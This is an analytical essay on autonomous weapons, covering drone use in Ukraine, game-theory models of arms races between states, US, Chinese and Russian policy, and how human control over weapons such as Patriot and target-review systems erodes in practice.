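Routine fighting may not require a huge number of pilots. Ukraine planned to make at least three million FPV drones in 2026, or about 8,200 a day. If each pilot flew five a day, roughly 1,640 pilots could use them all. Rest, training and casualties would raise that to several thousand, and each pilot needs a crew, but this is still a small part of a large army. Pilots are in short supply because skilled ones are hard to replace and the enemy hunts them. But this shortage is a strong argument for autonomous target selection only if an army wants to launch, say, 1,000 drones at once.

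### Speed

Christopher Korpela and Michael Saxon, two researchers at the US Military Academy at West Point, argued in an essay for the Army War College that an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. They imagined a machine under human control facing one that decides for itself, and expected the first to be overwhelmed because no person can match a microprocessor's speed. They acknowledged that this was an assumption, but thought it was likely a good one.

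Speed is a good argument for removing the human link in missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last six kilometres to a ship in 20 seconds. In that time the crew has to detect it, decide that it is hostile and leave the gun enough time to hit it. Navies therefore let these defensive guns fire automatically.

Attack drones usually leave more time. An ordinary Russian Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so a crew that detects one 10 kilometres away has about 200 seconds. At 500 kilometres an hour, the crew would have 72 seconds. Russia is moving towards faster drones. In August 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force said that jet-powered models made up as many as two-thirds of the attack drones in some strikes (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*), although propeller versions were still more common overall.

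Even so, Ukraine's rules require a person to confirm the interception of a Shahed, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. ThePrint reports the defence ministry's claim that interceptor drones stopped 33,000 drones of various types in March 2026, or more than 1,000 a day. The ministry has reasons to exaggerate, and some of those drones were probably slow and easy targets. But if the figure is roughly right, human confirmation has not prevented air defence on a very large scale. The pressure to abandon human confirmation will be greatest when hundreds of fast drones arrive together.

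Attacks on people and vehicles are rarely as urgent as defending a ship against a missile. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to reach a target 10 kilometres away. If a person takes five seconds to decide, a parked truck or a soldier in a trench will normally still be there. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour will have moved about 83 metres, but the drone's camera can follow it. A few seconds do sometimes matter, for example when a vehicle crosses a gap between two woods, but letting a truck escape is a much smaller loss than letting a missile reach a ship.

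Korpela and Saxon's scenario is most convincing when machines fight each other. If an enemy launches autonomous drones, the urgent task is to destroy them. An army could automate that and still require a person to approve any attack on the soldiers who launched them. The heads of the UN and the Red Cross make a similar distinction. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* reports that they want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as opposed to incoming missiles or infrastructure, along with any whose effects the user cannot predict. The need for speed is therefore a strong reason to keep automatic defences but a weak one for letting software target people.

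### What armies had deployed by late 2026

The evidence for widespread terminal guidance is strong, because manufacturers, soldiers and outside analysts all describe it. Its spread is recent. CSIS found that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, which puts the share that year at a minimum of half of one percent. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range attack drones to 2026. No comparable count for 2026 has appeared, so the current share is unknown, but it must be well above the 2024 minimum.

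The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone with a range of over 200 kilometres, gives an idea of the growth. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them against targets in Russia in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The source said that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting, which would mean at least 5,000 AI-guided drones.

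It is less clear how much of the targeting the Hornet does itself. The defence publisher Janes says the Hornet's system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026), which gives no sources, says that operators of Ukraine's AI drones confirm the targets that the software finds. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones fly to their targets autonomously on pre-programmed routes, but a drone can follow a route without selecting its target. There is fairly good evidence, largely from one unnamed source, that Ukraine uses AI on thousands of Hornets, but only weak evidence that the drones choose their own targets.

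In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako points out that armies write rules for equipment when they acquire it, but a software update a week later can greatly expand what it does. An update could let a drone that already finds targets attack them without waiting for approval. Another update could restore the approval step, as long as the drone still has a working link to its operator.

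The well-known Libyan case from 2020 is weaker evidence of autonomous attacks than its reputation suggests. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) attributed the attacks on retreating forces to armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", giving the Kargu-2 as an example, which leaves open which kind of weapon made any particular attack. The Panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", but it described no specific autonomous attack and named no one who died in one. The Kargu-2's maker denied that the drone attacks autonomously. According to EurAsian Times, the company's chief executive said an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack.

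His denial proves little, since the company also advertised the drone's ability to select targets. Witnesses could not have settled the matter either. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* observed that an autonomous drone looks just like any other. Good evidence places Kargu-2s in Libya, but the claim that one killed anybody without an operator is poorly supported. The Panel also listed the Harpy, which is designed to hunt radars, among the weapons sent to the same side. The Harpy attracted far less attention, although its autonomy is much less in doubt.

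The Ukrainian trial that New Scientist reported in June 2026 has a more direct source, Kokhanovskyy, who said that once the ten quadcopters had switched to a "Terminator" mode, nobody could see their video or call them back. Piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). But nobody has released video of the attack, Kyiv has not confirmed it, and something else could have killed the men in such a heavily contested area. The account is plausible, partly because it describes something Ukraine's rules appear to forbid, but its only source is one manufacturer.

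Nobody has established why the trial was not repeated. 24 Kanal attributes this to rules that require a person to make the final decision to strike. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* cites practical reasons from the technology site Ars Technica: fully autonomous drones might hit friendly troops or civilians, and it is unclear whether those in the trial chose and attacked targets as well as pilots would have. If the rules were the only obstacle, use could grow quickly once Ukraine relaxed them. Tom's Hardware reports that officials have discussed relaxing them with defence companies.

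Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Major Danylo Polozhukho, who serves in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the same of his unit. His statement is good evidence about that unit but weaker evidence about the whole army, especially since Fedorov has said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea. Russian officials have said little about their military AI since 2022. What outsiders know of Russia's V2U drone and the Zaporizhzhia strike comes mainly from Ukrainian examinations of wreckage. These examinations are better evidence than exists for Libya or the Ukrainian trial, though they come from Russia's enemy.

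Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts in 2026. They broadly agreed that assisted navigation and terminal guidance were common, but that weapons that did everything from navigation to target selection were not. Walrus thought both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely, and expected more use within 18 months. In November the Associated Press, in a report carried by the American station WFTV, wrote that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but that "widespread rollout hasn’t happened". The sentence attributes this to activists and gives no numbers, but the claim is credible because campaigners against these weapons have little reason to understate their spread and the interviews agree with it.

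Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who studies automated war, told the Los Angeles Times that countries find it much harder to give up a weapon once it has shown an advantage in battle. He thinks those seeking a ban have "basically lost that race". His general point is reasonable, but most of the advantage seen in Ukraine so far comes from terminal guidance, which a ban on autonomous weapons could still allow. In the one reported trial against soldiers, ten drones accounted for about two men and a truck, and ten piloted drones might have done as well.

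## Rivalry between states

Unlike Ukraine and Russia, which buy drones for a war they are already fighting, most governments buy weapons for wars that may never happen, so they worry less about today's jamming than about what a rival might have in ten years. The Arms Control Association reported that by 2019 the United States, Russia and several other countries were each claiming that they had to develop autonomous weapons to stop their adversaries from gaining an advantage. The argument behind these claims is that no state can safely hold back unless its rivals do too, so all of them will arm, including those that would prefer a world without the weapons.

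### Why both sides arm

A simple game between two states makes the argument precise. Each state chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either to arm by fielding autonomous weapons or to show restraint by keeping a person in charge of each attack. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the state choosing.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 3 | 0 |
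| **State arms** | 5 | 1 |

A state that arms alone gains a military advantage, for a payoff of 5. If both states arm, each has paid for the weapons and neither is ahead, so each gets only 1.

If the rival holds back, the state gets a payoff of 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If the rival arms, the state gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. The state does better by arming in either case, and so does its rival. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone cannot solve it, because a state that believed its rival's promise to hold back would still prefer to arm.

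### When the problem is trust

This result depends on the assumption that a state would rather be the only one with autonomous weapons than have no state field them. A government might disagree if it expected the weapons to malfunction, to start a war by accident or to spread to its weaker enemies within a few years. Suppose instead that joint restraint is worth 5 and arming alone only 3, while the other two payoffs stay the same.

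A state now prefers restraint if it is sure its rival will show restraint, but it will still arm if it expects the rival to arm, because arming is then worth 1 and restraint 0. Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 5p on average, and arming is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so restraint is the better choice if p is more than one third.

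The state needs more trust if being the only one without the weapons would do it more harm. If it could lose a war as a result, and the 0 becomes −5, p has to be more than three quarters. Two governments that both want restraint could therefore still arm because neither trusts the other enough.

Reassurance can work in this second game, because raising p above the threshold changes the choice. But a minister who announces that a race has begun gives the rival a reason to lower its estimate of p, and so can help cause the race.

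### How long a breach stays hidden

Real states choose repeatedly whether to arm. They watch each other for decades, and each can respond to a breach by arming as well. Suppose each shows restraint until it discovers that the other has armed, and then arms for good.

Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. If a period is a year, a patient government has a δ close to 1. A government that expects to lose power soon has a lower δ, because it may not be in office to receive later payoffs. Let T be the payoff from arming alone, R the payoff from joint restraint and P the payoff when both arm. As in the first game, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1.

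If both states keep to restraint, each gets R every year. The total, R + Rδ + Rδ² + …, is R/(1 − δ). If one state secretly arms and the other takes k years to find out, the first gets T for k years and P in every year after that. Its total is

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. δ must be at least 0.5 if a breach goes unseen for one year, about 0.87 for five years, and about 0.93 for ten. A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep an agreement if its rival could discover a breach within six years, but not if the rival took seven.

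In this model, the states face a prisoner's dilemma whether or not restraint holds, so rivalry alone does not rule out restraint. Restraint fails when detecting a breach takes too long relative to how patient the states are. Detection could be slow for autonomous weapons, because a breach may be only a change of software.

k has to include the time a state takes to respond to cheating as well as the time it takes to notice it. A state that already owns suitable drones and keeps tested targeting software in reserve could respond within weeks, but having them would also make it easier for that state to cheat.

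Restraint also becomes easier if a state gains less by cheating. If arming while the rival does not is worth 4 rather than 5, perhaps because the rival has good defences against drones, the right-hand side falls to one third. With a five-year delay, restraint then requires a δ of only about 0.80.

In the model, restraint can last, but so can an arms race, since neither state gains by stopping alone. If states threaten to arm permanently in response to cheating, a single false report would be enough to end the agreement. Real governments would therefore want a milder response, which would deter less. The threat also wouldn't deter a state that could win a war outright before anyone discovered its secret weapons.

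### What the United States, China and Russia are doing

The United States publishes the most about its plans. In its 2027 budget, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones and related systems, a multi-year sum, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The request includes $4.5 billion for software and controls that would let autonomous systems work together, and $4.3 billion for exercises, support and operators. With another $1 billion from the ordinary budget, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would receive $54.6 billion. It received $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), so its funding would grow about 240-fold.

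Congress had not approved this increase by late 2026. The Pentagon wants the $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The defence bills moving through the regular process contained only the other $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Even that $1 billion would be more than four times what the group had in 2026. One of the Senate bills would restrict the group's money until the Pentagon submits reports it already owes Congress.

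The administration wants $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, but the House has proposed $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate has stalled, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Leading Republican appropriators object to funding major Pentagon priorities through reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). In November, appropriators cut the request for Golden Dome, a missile defence programme that relies on the same procedure, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. But Congress provided about $152 billion for defence through reconciliation in 2025, so the Pentagon may still get some of the money it wants.

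The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, by October 2027. The command would have its own powers to buy and deploy autonomous systems. It would also give these systems the kind of permanent institution that Thomas Hughes thought made a technology hard to change. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up money depends on the same doubtful bill.

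The Pentagon wants to go from thousands of one-way attack drones to millions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Not all of these drones choose their own targets, so the term "autonomous weapons" fits them only loosely.

American policy has never prohibited autonomous weapons. Since 2012 it has required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive that contains this rule. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using AI that does not fully do what people intend. In October Hegseth asked officials which rules they could remove without new legislation. His request concerned obstacles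 to new technology in general and did not single out human control.

Neither China nor Russia publishes a comparable figure for autonomous weapons. In 2019 China was reportedly developing autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for use in the air, on land and at sea. Its stated policy sounds more restrictive than the American one. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a weapon would have to have all five listed features to count as unacceptable. Two of these are that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns to do things beyond what people expected. Few generals would want a weapon like that, so the proposal would still allow China to build most of the autonomous weapons under discussion.

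Russia had by then shown armed ground robots with some autonomy, including the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, and President Putin had stressed the importance of leading in AI. Russia, the United States and Britain were among the states that had blocked talks on a ban at the CCW. More recent evidence about what Russia builds comes mostly from wreckage in Ukraine, which is a poor basis for anyone in Washington or Beijing to estimate p, and outsiders can easily assume the worst about programmes they cannot see.

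### Arms race or security dilemma

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, denies that states are in an AI arms race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. By that test, two or more rivals are in an arms race when they increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, which Scharre thought far too little to count as an arms race. He also noted that AI is a general technology, like electricity, so nobody can count it the way they count battleships.

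According to Rodriguez's summary of a later interview, Scharre still put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition". But the 2027 request includes $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, about 7 percent of the total. Although this category is much broader than the research Scharre counted, since it includes data centres and defences against drones, even half of it would be several times the share he gave.

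The total request is 44 percent higher than the 2026 budget. If Congress approved everything except the reconciliation money, the increase would be about 9 percent, and with the House's $60 billion it would be about 15 percent. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. The United States could therefore pass the spending half of Wallace's test in 2027.

The other half is probably not met. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year before inflation, although outside analysts believe its real spending is higher. Russia's has risen steeply, but mainly because of the war in Ukraine. Much of the American increase would go to munitions, factories, missile defence and barracks. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that someone who picks the right statistics can tell any story about who is winning. Selective statistics can also be used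 to argue either that there is a race or that there isn't.

Scharre instead describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond. This can happen without unusual spending. He quotes Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, who asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". If each side automates to keep up, neither gains an advantage and both have less control over the fighting.

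Scharre is probably still right that the competition is a security dilemma rather than an arms race, but a security dilemma is enough to make states arm against their own interests. His argument matters more for what governments should do. If the competition comes partly from fear, governments can reduce it by showing one another how they test and control their weapons, and can make it worse by calling it an arms race.

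Kempkey and colleagues weighed his argument in their August 2026 paper on how smaller wars could raise the risk of a war between great powers. They think it close to certain that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. The link between faster development and a greater chance of great-power war is much less certain, but they give three reasons to expect it. Leaders who think AI favours the attacker may want to strike first, faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and past arms races have been most dangerous between established rivals, such as the United States and China.

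They weigh this against Scharre's objection, the evidence from Ukraine that cheap drones may favour the defender, and the fact that arms races do not reliably cause wars. They conclude that the added risk is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though they repeat Scharre's point about spending without checking it against the 2027 request.

None of this shows which of the two games rival states are playing. Officials who say that their rivals leave them no choice could be in either one, because a state that expects its rival to arm will arm in both. Telling the games apart would require knowing what a government would do if it were sure its rival would hold back, and no government has been in that position.

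Some programmes may fit neither game. The Arms Control Association found that the United States and other countries were developing robotic weapons largely because their own armed forces wanted them. American naval analysts thought that hundreds of robotic vessels might cost no more than one modern destroyer. A navy that believes this will want the vessels even if its rival builds none. If both sides would rather both have a weapon than neither, they have no shared interest in restraint for an agreement to protect. However, a person can still choose a robotic ship's targets, so this is better evidence that armed forces want robots than that they want autonomous weapons.

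The game between rival states probably differs from weapon to weapon. Most navies would keep automatic anti-missile guns whatever their rivals did, but two nuclear powers may both be safest if neither has swarms that can hunt missile submarines. Drones that search for soldiers and vehicles fall between these cases. The prisoner's dilemma probably describes them well in a war with heavy jamming, when an army can use any advantage immediately, but less well in peacetime, when the gain is uncertain and the risks are shared.

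### Reasons to hold back

Accidents are a weaker reason for restraint than they might seem. They should make any army cautious, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill its own side, but armed forces accept many accidents. Scharre notes that accidents caused nearly a third of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. He also describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose crashes killed 30 service members during its development. Nineteen of them died in a crash caused by a dangerous airflow condition. The programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of that condition because it was under pressure to keep to its schedule. The Pentagon continued the programme after the crash. Fear of a rival makes such short cuts more tempting.

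**Unintended escalation** is a stronger reason, because it could harm a government far more than the crash of an aircraft. Two navies might have autonomous boats that patrol the same waters and fire on anything that seems to be attacking them. If a false alarm made one boat fire, the other side's boats would return fire, and others nearby would join in before an officer on either side understood what was happening. If the boats meet 50 times a day and one meeting in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 84 percent. Requiring a person to approve return fire, even on only one side, might stop the exchange after the first shots.

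Financial markets have already had accidents of this kind, called flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices change suddenly. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. As Scharre says, states have no regulator above them and would have to agree on such limits themselves.

The Arms Control Association describes swarms of drones that search for an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, which the enemy relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack. If Russia or China thought, even wrongly, that a swarm was about to find its submarines and launchers, it might launch its nuclear missiles before it lost them.

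If such dangers reduce the value of both sides arming in the first game from 1 to −1, a state that expects its rival to arm does better to hold back and get 0. But each state would still prefer to be the only one that arms, so the shared danger can also encourage it to rush to arm first and leave its rival to back down.

**Loss of command** worries political leaders and officers alike, because both want forces that obey orders. If fighting moves faster than they can follow, they may be unable to limit a war or make a ceasefire hold. This gives them a real incentive for restraint, which Scharre counts on, but the incentive is weaker once a war has begun and losing ground becomes the more immediate concern.

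**Spread to weaker enemies** should concern the strongest states most, because they have the largest advantage to lose. Kempkey and colleagues describe how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn from recent wars. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Shahed-type drones. The use of Iranian designs in Ukraine has provided lessons for weapons that later went to Hezbollah and the Houthis in Yemen. Targeting software could follow the same routes, and would be easier to send than a drone. However, a state gains little by holding back if its rivals will supply the same enemies anyway.

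States have acted on these incentives to some extent, mostly by regulating themselves. The United States published ethical principles for military AI in 2020, and in 2021 ordered a new system for testing it. Scharre thought the country had done more than any other to promote responsible use, even though a 2019 RAND Corporation study had found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe. These steps governed how the United States would build and control its weapons, but did not limit how many it could have. A later administration could also weaken them without anyone's consent, and Hegseth's view that delay is the greater danger suggests that this could happen. Congress has withheld much of his funding, but over budget procedure and overdue reports, and hardly at all over machines choosing targets.

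The clearest joint step came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to make because neither government was known to want a machine to take that decision. It included no means of verification and did not cover conventional weapons.

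## Whether human control survives in practice

Armed forces often promise to keep people in control of conventional weapons, despite strong reasons to automate them. Human control can fail even if nobody breaks this promise, because the people who approve attacks may no longer have the time, knowledge or practice to do it properly.

### How control slips away

In a hypothetical air-defence unit, ten operators sort the aircraft on their radar screens into friendly, hostile and unknown. Each can follow ten aircraft, so the unit can handle 100. The army installs software that does the sorting, and the operators now only check the results. Checking is easier, so the army cuts the crew to three. The unit still copes well, so commanders give it a larger area with 200 aircraft.

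If the software then turns out to be unreliable, three operators can sort 30 aircraft by hand and have to ignore the other 170. The army would need 17 more trained operators to sort them all, and until it had them, switching off the software could be more dangerous than leaving it on. The army would have given up human control through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable at the time, without anyone deciding to do so.

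Operators also lose skill over time. If the software makes a mistake on one aircraft in 1,000 and an operator checks 50 aircraft a shift, she will encounter a mistake about once every 20 shifts, which gives her little practice at spotting them. A newcomer who has never sorted aircraft by hand will know even less about what to look for.

The United States is now building careers around autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had until December 4 to direct the services on career fields in robotics. The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned capabilities quickly, and it does not mention human judgment. The new specialists may be the people best able to tell when a machine is wrong. But the more units an army organises around automation, the more people it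 has to retrain if it decides to reverse the change.

Armies sometimes move toward autonomy deliberately. In 2017 the US Army described a planned progression from tethered machines through remote control and semi-autonomous functions to full autonomy, according to the Arms Control Association. In response to the risk to soldiers' skills, the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", the association reported.

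### Air defence and the Patriot shootings

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that human control has already weakened in air defence. Governments can set norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate, openly by negotiating rules, but armed forces can also set them through practice, without discussing them. One army lets its operators supervise a system instead of making the decisions, other armies buy similar systems and do the same, and after some decades the smaller role seems normal. Diplomats who then debate how much control to require start from what armies already do.

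At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems. The two researchers catalogued 28 of these systems and studied failures involving four of them. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have little to do for hours and then have seconds to judge whether the system's assessment is correct.

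One of their cases is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet did not respond to the battery's friend-or-foe signal. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

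On April 2 a Patriot killed Nathan White, an American Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that a commander had told crews to ready their launchers but had not told them to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units. The Board noted that this created millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. If there were three million chances and each carried a one-in-a-million risk, at least one dangerous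 error would be 95 percent likely.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, so an army can at least recognise that it has automated too much. But Bode and Watts found that armies changed their tactics after failures like these without reconsidering further automation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, later warned that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in when it makes a mistake.

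The other three cases fit the argument less well. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system "performed as designed", according to the Pentagon, but it could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and the crew misread some of what it displayed. In 2014 a Buk missile launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298. The launcher was operating without its usual command vehicle, and its crew probably had no access to civilian air traffic information. In 2020 an Iranian Tor system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176. A Tor can reportedly identify a target and launch a missile eight seconds later.

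These cases are good evidence that a person at the controls does not guarantee meaningful control, but weaker evidence that automation took control away. Nobody knows how much automation the Buk crew used, and Iran blamed human error for the 2020 shootdown. A study of failures also cannot establish how often supervised systems fail.

Practice in air defence also does not show what armies do elsewhere. Ukraine still requires a person to confirm the interception of a Shahed drone, although automatic fire would be faster. Scharre found a contrast even within the American armed forces, between Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system. Navy captains set detailed rules for when Aegis may fire automatically, and crews can block firing with a physical switch.

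### What a person needs in order to control a weapon

Bode and Watts derive three conditions for human control from their cases. An operator has to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surroundings, and be able to question the machine's choice. They add that the operator should be able to abort an attack. Automation often removes the time needed to question a choice.

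An operator can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could have held fire, but lacked information about the airspace. A soldier who launches a drone without an antenna may know the weapon and the place well but be unable to stop the drone. Someone watching an automatic gun can stop it, but perhaps not before it has fired at the wrong target.

Control also requires someone to answer for the result, and this responsibility is the easiest part of control to preserve in written policy. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), commanders and agency heads remain responsible and accountable for lawful use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz note that this keeps accountability within the military chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators.

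But a commander can be accountable for a weapon she cannot control. *Warfare*, a 2026 encyclopedia entry, describes the resulting "accountability gap". A machine has no criminal intent, so criminal law cannot deter it, and punishing the person who switched it on may seem unfair if the weapon did something unpredictable. The entry also gives the reply that a person still decided to use the weapon. That reply is most convincing when the person knew, or should have known, how the weapon might fail. Responsibility therefore depends on testing the weapon and giving the results to its users.

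### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

The British group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the group wanted the law to require such control over each attack. The American standard, set by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

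The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 paper in which the American government called it "a flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify the wording when it last updated the directive.

For example, a commander might send a drone to search 25 square kilometres of desert for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. She could meet the American standard if she had good reason to think that all such radars there belonged to the enemy. Under Article 36's standard, she would need control over each attack. She may not have that control if every strike on a radar counts as an attack, because she does not know where or when the drone will strike. But if the whole mission counts as one attack, she may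 meet both standards.

Other governments mix the two vocabularies. Britain's defence ministry promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A French admiral said in an AFP report that a commander always has "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the situation (Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, 2026). A list of what the weapon and its crew must be able to do therefore settles more than the choice between "meaningful" and "appropriate".

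Directive 3000.09 does contain some firmer rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) reminded Hegseth that its procedures are meant to keep weapons within a geographic area and let people stop their operation. The directive also requires weapons to perform well "under realistic conditions", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Gallego feared that a hurried rewrite would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

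The directive does not seem to have changed in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The White House memorandum of June 5 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published one by early December. In mid-November, AFP still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American position. The Pentagon could, however, have issued a revision without publishing it.

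After the update, the Pentagon has to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews could help the Pentagon tighten its rules soon after an accident. They could also let the Pentagon loosen the rules each year through changes that might each seem too small to oppose.

Congress could make this harder by putting the requirements into law. The Senate's draft would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. It would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets. These details would strengthen human control more than another definition of "appropriate" would. But the Arms Control Association reported that it was uncertain whether the draft would become law, and that the House version was less specific and left more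 to the Pentagon's discretion.

Even clear rules can fail in practice. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to give a rate for all 300. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. Still, it is worrying that three officials did not know whether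 anyone would monitor a weapon or targeting tool in use.

### Reviewing a thousand targets

AI also proposes targets for people to approve. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon if a person actually decides on each attack, but it differs little from one if the approval is a formality. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, asked in Gulf News how armies can ensure that an operator does more than "rubber stamp" the machine's recommendations.

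Human control depends partly on having enough reviewers. A person who spends 20 seconds on each target can review 180 an hour, so six reviewers can keep up with 1,000 proposed targets an hour. At five minutes per target, a person can review only 12 an hour, and keeping up would take 84 reviewers.

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said officers mainly checked whether the target was male. They also said an internal check had found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

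The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' descriptions are detailed, but outsiders cannot check how typical the 20 seconds were or how many of the people on the list Israel attacked on that basis.

If the account is accurate, a shortage of reviewers is a poor excuse. Reviewing 37,000 names for five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, and 13 people working eight hours a day could finish in a month.

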